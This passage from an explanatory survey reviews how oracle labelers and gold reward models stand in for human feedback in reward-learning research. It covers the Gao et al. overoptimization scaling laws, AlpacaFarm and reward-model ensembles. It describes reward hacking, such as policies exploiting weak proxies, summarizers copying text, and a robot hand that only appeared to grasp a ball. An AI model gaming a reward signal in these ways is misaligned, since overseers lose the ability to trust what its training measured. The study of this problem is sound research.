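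This is direct evidence that a result from simulated feedback can carry over to people, but it covers only one pair of methods, and only Reacher appeared in both tests with fixed recordings. None of the eight participants was an author, but seven worked or studied in computing fields, including three in reinforcement learning, so they weren't typical members of the public.

### The dispute over hidden rewards

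Tu and colleagues object to the oracle on principle, arguing that relying on a hidden reward undermines the original purpose of preference learning. This is a good reason not to build a practical system around an oracle, because anyone who has the reward can train the agent on it directly. It is a weaker argument against using an oracle in an experiment, where the hidden reward lets researchers measure what the agent has learned. Tu and colleagues themselves call the scripted teacher a compromise for studying algorithms when people are not available to answer.

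The experiments with language-model labels also still depend on the hidden reward. The researchers measured how often the model's labels matched the oracle's, and they compared the resulting agents with agents trained with the oracle. After they added the second question and had the model write improved versions of some clips, its labels matched the oracle's in 72.3 percent of pairs, and its agents succeeded about as often as the oracle's or more often. The researchers could have counted successful button presses without the oracle, but they needed it to count wrong labels.

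Muslimani and Taylor accept that simulated labelers allow efficient and controlled evaluation, but they consider tests with real people essential, citing Metcalf and colleagues' results as a reason. Control matters most when an agent learns while its behavior is being labeled. Two methods soon produce different clips, so people can't give both the same labels, and any difference in the results may come from the labelers. An oracle at least judges both sets of clips by the same rule. Reusable human datasets offer similar control for recorded behavior, but they contain no labels for new behavior an agent discovers.

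The oracle's consistency also limits what it can be used to test. Tests with it can show that a learning algorithm fails even with perfect labels, but not that a reward model is based on wrong assumptions about how people choose. Adding random errors doesn't fully solve this, because the crowd's labels in Metcalf and colleagues' experiment still differed from the oracle's after a majority vote had removed most random errors.

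Small human studies can fill part of the gap if the effect is large. Eight people were enough for Kharyal and colleagues because the new method nearly doubled the return in Hopper. Confirming an improvement of a few percent would take many more people or runs, and researchers are most likely to rely on an oracle alone when the improvement is that small.

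## From the game score to the gold reward model

Unlike an Atari game, a summary or an answer to a question has no built-in score. So when researchers began to train language models on human comparisons, they had no true reward from which an oracle labeler could compute labels.

People often disagree with simple formulas for the quality of text. ROUGE, for example, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary that a person wrote. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human labels for each. Its summaries had lower ROUGE scores than those of a model trained on reference summaries, yet labelers preferred them for 97 percent of the Reddit posts and 80 percent of the articles.

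Human judgments don't provide a fixed set of correct answers either. When the researchers picked the best of four outputs, they agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time. When judging the sentiment of a text, they agreed with their hired labelers only 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

### A sentiment classifier as the known reward

Three of the researchers behind the 2017 experiments also worked on this paper, which includes a test much like the earlier ones. The language model received a short excerpt from a book and continued it by 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). For the true reward, Ziegler and colleagues trained a small network on Amazon reviews to predict whether a review is positive. If the network gives a text $y$ that follows the excerpt $x$ a probability $p$ of being positive, the reward is the log odds

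$$r_s(x, y) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so a text with a 90 percent chance earns about 2.2 and one with a 99 percent chance earns about 4.6. In place of a person, a program always selected the continuation with the higher $r_s$. This is the 2017 oracle labeler with a classifier's output in place of the game score.

With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the language model earned nearly as much reward as one trained directly on $r_s$. Early on, training on the learned reward sometimes led to faster progress than training on $r_s$, as it had in the robot tasks.

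The known reward also let the researchers estimate the best possible result. They penalized the language model for moving away from its starting version $\rho$. If $\beta$ is the strength of this penalty, the ideal policy is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r_s(x,y)/\beta}$$

The researchers estimated its reward by drawing many continuations from $\rho$ and giving more weight to those with a high $r_s$. The trained models were still well below this ceiling after 2 million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

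They then replaced the classifier with people, who picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. People preferred a model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the classifier-trained model in 77 percent of contexts. The classifier had learned to recognize satisfied customers, and people probably look for something slightly different in a happy passage of fiction. However, the comparison favors the human labels, because workers from the same labeling company provided them and judged the results. The oracle had a similar advantage in the Atari experiments, where the game score both determined its labels and measured the results.

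Later researchers used the same kind of simulated reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and used a larger sentiment classifier as the true reward. The researchers generated four completions for each of 25,000 film review openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs in each set, for a total of 150,000.

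### A reward model in the role of the score

A sentiment classifier can measure only one quality of a text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted a ground truth for whether an answer is good in general. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, its instruction-following language model. They treated this gold reward model's scores as correct by definition.

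A language model wrote two answers to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the program marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 comparisons this way and kept 10,000 for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and dropped two smaller proxies whose predictions were close to chance. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to measure whether the language model's answers had really improved.

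They tried to increase the proxy reward with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the language model unchanged, draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The labels were deterministic, as in the Atari experiments. Gao and colleagues tried drawing them at random, but the results were noisier. Deterministic labels don't show how confident the gold model is, so they later rescaled the proxies' outputs using labels that included this confidence. They also shifted all scores so that the starting model averaged zero.

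One of their examples shows the effect of optimizing against a weak proxy, in this case one with 12 million parameters. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a rambling answer about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34.

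From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than the correct one. Within the experiment, the pothole is therefore the better answer, even though it looks odd to a person. The researchers based their fits on averages over many prompts, which show a much smoother trend than a single riddle does.

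### How far a policy has moved

To compare runs, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the policy $\pi$ from its starting version $\pi_{\text{init}}$. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

For each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the divergence takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become, then averages over answers from the new policy. It is zero if nothing has changed, and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if every answer the new policy gives has become twice as likely.

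For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so the researchers used its square root as the distance:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

For best-of-$n$ sampling, they calculated the divergence directly from the number of answers:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing from 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats, or $d \approx 2.4$. Choosing from 60,000 gives about 10 nats, or $d \approx 3.2$, so 60 times as many answers increase the distance by only a third.

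### Two formulas for overoptimization

In both kinds of experiment, the gold score first rose with the distance and later fell. For best-of-$n$ sampling, a simple curve fitted the results well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

In each formula, $\alpha$ stands for the initial gain from optimizing and $\beta$ for the damage that builds up with distance. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength in the sentiment task. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and its training data.

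The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(A figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so

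$$\log d^* = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$ sampling. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, it has fallen only to about 1.16. According to the formula, the score returns to zero at $d = 5$, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

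Now suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ for reinforcement learning. Then $\log d^* = 1.5$, so the peak is at $d \approx 4.5$, or about 20 nats, with a gold score of about 1.8. The score falls to 0.8 at $d = 10$ and reaches zero at about $d = 12$. A slightly better proxy, with $\beta = 0.35$, moves the peak out to $d \approx 6.4$ and raises its height to 2.2.

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several others, and they note that it probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

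Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the language model could move further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance, whatever their size. The size of the language model had less effect than the researchers expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gave better answers before optimization than one with 1.2 billion and improved less during it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

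KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling. Reinforcement learning used far more of it for the same improvement, perhaps partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

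### The two designs side by side

The gold-model experiment has nearly the same parts as the 2018 Atari experiment:

| | Ibarz and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of truth | Game score, with a penalty for the end of a game in most games | Output of a reward model that learned from people |
| What the labeler compares | Two 25-step clips of play | Two answers to the same prompt |
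| Labeling rule | Higher total wins | Higher gold score wins |
| Ties | Count as half a win for each clip; very common in some games | No separate rule; exact ties should be very rare |
| Number of labels | Up to 6,800, plus automatic labels in some runs | 100,000, including 10,000 for testing |
| Fresh or fixed labels | Fresh labels after each round, except in the frozen-model test | Fixed before optimization begins |
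| Measure of optimization | Steps of training | KL divergence from the starting policy, or its square root |

The second row omits an important difference. An Atari clip is a small piece of a long game, while the gold model scores a whole answer. Nothing that happens later can change the value of that answer, so the gold-model setup has no equivalent of the Seaquest submarine's failure to surface.

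The newer results are also easier to compare because they measure optimization by KL divergence, which shows how much the model has changed, rather than by training steps. After 50 million steps, one Atari agent might have found a completely new way to play while another had barely changed. KL divergence still works best for comparing runs that use the same method.

Gao and colleagues cite the two Atari papers as the origin of training with human feedback, not as the source of their synthetic design. They don't cite the simulated sentiment task. The designs share a structure, but Gao and colleagues don't present theirs as a development of the earlier ones.

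### What repeated labeling should gain

Gao and colleagues did not test fresh labels, but they used their formula to predict what these would achieve. Suppose the researchers collect new labels and train a new proxy $k$ times, and the policy moves a distance $d/k$ each time. If every round follows the same curve and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

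The gain over a single round is therefore $\beta d \log k$. In the example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, dividing the distance of 4.5 into four rounds would add about 2.5 to the gold score of 1.8.

This can't continue indefinitely. The peak of the new curve is $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high, so 500 rounds, the number in a full Atari run, would raise the best possible score from 1.8 to about 900. The researchers expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds and call for more work on where that happens.

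The Atari results only partly agree with this prediction. Fresh labels prevented lasting reward hacking. But Ibarz and colleagues saw a clear benefit in only three of nine games, while the formula predicts one whenever $\beta$ is positive. Nobody measured a KL divergence for the Atari agents, so the size of the gain can't be compared with the formula's prediction.

The frozen Atari models had also learned from labels collected over a whole run, whereas a single round in the formula uses only labels on the starting policy. The 2017 test with all labels collected at the start is a closer match, and its poor results fit the prediction. Overoptimization tended to decrease over the four rounds in Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, which also fits the prediction.

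Results with human labels are mixed. In the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues found no difference between 5,000 labels collected in advance and 5,000 collected during training. For summaries, people preferred the model whose labels were collected during training about two times out of three. They still recommended collecting labels in large batches, because continuous labeling made the software harder to debug and let bad labels into training before anyone noticed them.

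### A truth learned from people

Replacing the game score with a gold model changes what the experiment can show. An Atari game awards points by fixed rules that don't depend on the reward model trained to predict them. A gold model is itself a reward model fitted to human comparisons, and it makes errors.

Write $h$ for how good a person would consider an answer on reflection, $s$ for the gold model's error and $e$ for the proxy's error in copying the gold model. With all scores on the same scale,

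$$\text{gold} = h + s, \qquad \text{proxy} = h + s + e$$

The experiment measures $e$, the difference between the proxy and the gold model, but the difference that matters to a user is $s + e$. For example, if both models overrate long answers, a policy that learns to write longer ones will seem to improve by both scores, even after its answers become longer than people want.

The size of $e$ is a second difficulty, because it may be easier for a proxy to copy another network of the same kind than to copy a person. Gao and colleagues used the same GPT-3 architecture for the proxy and gold models, and they acknowledge that their results might not transfer to real labels because reward models can be strongly correlated with one another.

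They call the missing $s$ the main limitation of their work, though they describe it more broadly, as any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Copying human labels perfectly would not remove this mismatch, because people can mislabel what they see, as they did when a robot hand only appeared to grasp a ball.

In an example from language, the summarization models of Ziegler and colleagues copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred the results to human-written reference summaries for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles. The researchers had asked the labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers also suspect that some labelers saved time by checking mainly whether a summary was copied. A gold model trained on these labels would reward copying too, so copying would count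 as success in the experiment.

### Disagreement among simulated labelers

A single gold model always gives the same answer to the same pair, so it doesn't reproduce the way people disagree with one another and with themselves. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated this disagreement using commercial language models that received written instructions for comparing two answers. The researchers combined different models, instructions and examples to make 13 labelers, then reversed 25 percent of the labels at random. A thousand comparisons cost 6 dollars, against 300 dollars for crowdworkers. At the crowdworkers' rate, the 100,000 labels in the gold-model experiment would have cost 30,000 dollars.

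GPT-4 with a single set of instructions did nearly as well as a person on the usual test, agreement with human judgments, but training on its labels gave different results from training on human labels. It agreed with the majority of three people on 65 percent of pairs, and another person agreed with that majority on 66 percent. With human labels or the varied simulated ones, people's or the simulator's approval of the answers rose and then fell as the learned reward increased. Dubois and colleagues saw no such fall with GPT-4 alone. Best-of-1,024 sampling also ranked well above reinforcement learning with GPT-4 alone, the opposite of the ranking with human labels.

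They attribute this to variability, which makes the reward model less accurate. To measure it, they compared a single label with the majority of three others from the same source:

| Source of labels | Average disagreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with one set of instructions | 0.10 |
| 13 simulated labelers | 0.26 |
| People | 0.35 |
| 13 simulated labelers, with 25 percent of labels reversed | 0.43 |

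But variability can't be necessary for overoptimization, since Gao and colleagues found it with labels that contained no randomness. Consistent labels may only delay the point at which performance starts to fall. The reward model in *AlpacaFarm* was also larger than any of the proxies in the gold-model experiment, and larger proxies can withstand more optimization, so the GPT-4 runs may have stopped before reaching the peak.

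The simulator showed accurately which training methods work best, which was its main task. Its ranking of methods and existing models correlated at 0.98 with the ranking in the human experiments, or 0.94 without the models that the researchers had not trained. But the most realistic simulated labels did not produce the best language model. People preferred the answers of the model trained on them to those of a standard reference model 43 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent before any of this training. The figure was 50 percent for a model trained on the GPT-4 labels and 55 percent for one trained on human labels. A realistic simulator also copies the faults of human labeling, which makes it more useful for testing methods but less useful for training a model that people will use.

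Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reintroduced random errors to the gold-model design. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from *AlpacaFarm*, trained on human preferences, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They ran the experiment both with perfect labels and with 25 percent of the labels reversed, because people labeling the same text often disagree about a quarter of the time or more.

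An error rate is not the same as a rate of disagreement, however. If two labelers each reverse a quarter of the correct labels independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

They therefore agree on 62.5 percent of pairs, near the low end of the 60 to 75 percent that Coste and colleagues cite for people. To reach 75 percent agreement, each labeler would have to make errors on only about 15 percent of pairs. Errors spread evenly over all pairs are also unrealistic, because people disagree most about answers of similar quality.

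The researchers wanted to know whether several proxies together are harder to exploit than one. They trained five on the same labels with different random seeds and combined the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_5$ in three ways. One was the plain average. Another used the lowest of the five rewards, so that a single proxy with a sensible judgment could stop the policy from exploiting the other four. The last subtracted a penalty when the proxies disagreed:

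$$R = \bar R - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(R_i - \bar R)^2$$

where $\bar R$ is their average and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If four proxies give an answer 1 and the fifth gives it 6, the average is 2 and the lowest reward is 1. The variance is 4, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalized reward is 0.

With perfect labels, all three ways prevented overoptimization in best-of-$n$ sampling. With reversed labels, the average no longer prevented it, but the other two still did. Combining proxies improved the final gold score over using one proxy by up to about 30 percent with perfect labels and 75 percent with reversed ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest reward and the penalized reward reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty removed it.

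The 2017 agents trained on a plain average of three reward models. The weakness of averaging would not have shown up in those experiments because the oracle labels were perfect. In best-of-$n$ sampling, it appeared only after the researchers added errors to the labels. The five language-model proxies were also built on the same pretrained network, so they could share errors that would not show up as disagreement between them.

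### Gold models in 2025 and 2026

Gold models remain a common substitute for human labelers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses one to study overoptimization without paying for human feedback, and argues that the gold model should be much larger than its proxy. It compares human judgment to a very large reward model that even a big company's proxy can copy only imperfectly. A small network copying a big one recreates this problem on a smaller scale. The argument works if people are hard to copy mainly because their judgment is complex, but it doesn't account for inconsistent or mistaken human labels.

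Some researchers write a proxy's errors by hand instead of training a proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a reward model for summaries as the true reward. The proxy is identical to it except among the highest-scoring answers, where the order is reversed so that a better answer gets a lower proxy score. The Mirage reward in the maze had a similar planted error. Because the experimenters know exactly where the proxy is wrong, they can test how well a method such as best-of-$n$ sampling copes with the error, but they can't learn from the test what errors a trained proxy would make.

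Researchers have also used gold models to compare different kinds of proxy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied proxies that read two stories and write which is better. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. Its choices matched the votes on 79 percent of 1,000 other pairs. The gold model then labeled about 21,800 further pairs for training proxies with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some proxies gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

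At every size, the proxies that reasoned matched the gold model's labels more often than those that gave only a verdict. The researchers then used each proxy to train a language model, which repeatedly wrote two stories and learned from the proxy's choice between them. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only proxies led to stories with a higher peak gold rating. A reasoning proxy taken partway through its training, when it matched 79.2 percent of the gold labels, also led to better stories than a later version that matched 82.3 percent. As with the robot arm that pressed buttons, agreement with the labeler poorly predicted how well a reward would work in training.

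It is less clear whether people would prefer the same stories. The gold model gives only a verdict, and all the models come from the Qwen3 family, so Raychev and colleagues suggest that the gold model and the verdict-only proxies may share preferences that the reasoning proxies lack. In one of the winning runs, 94 percent of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A person reading several of them would notice this at once, but a gold model comparing two stories at a time can easily miss it.

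To check the result, the researchers had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings. It chose the story from the verdict-only side 42 times, or 52.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 42 to 63 percent), which they call inconclusive. The second judge could not have settled the question anyway, because it belongs to the same family and also gives only a verdict.

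Arguments about deployed AI systems can also rest on experiments that use simulated labels in place of human ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the results of Gao and colleagues as evidence that stronger optimization can turn aligned behavior into misaligned behavior, but warns that the "ground truth" was a fixed gold model standing in for human labels. The rise and fall of the gold score is evidence that optimizing against an imperfect copy of a reward model eventually lowers the original model's score. The distance from the initial policy at which this decline begins is harder to apply to a deployed system, because it depends on how closely the proxy copies its source, and a proxy trained on human labels copies people rather than another network.
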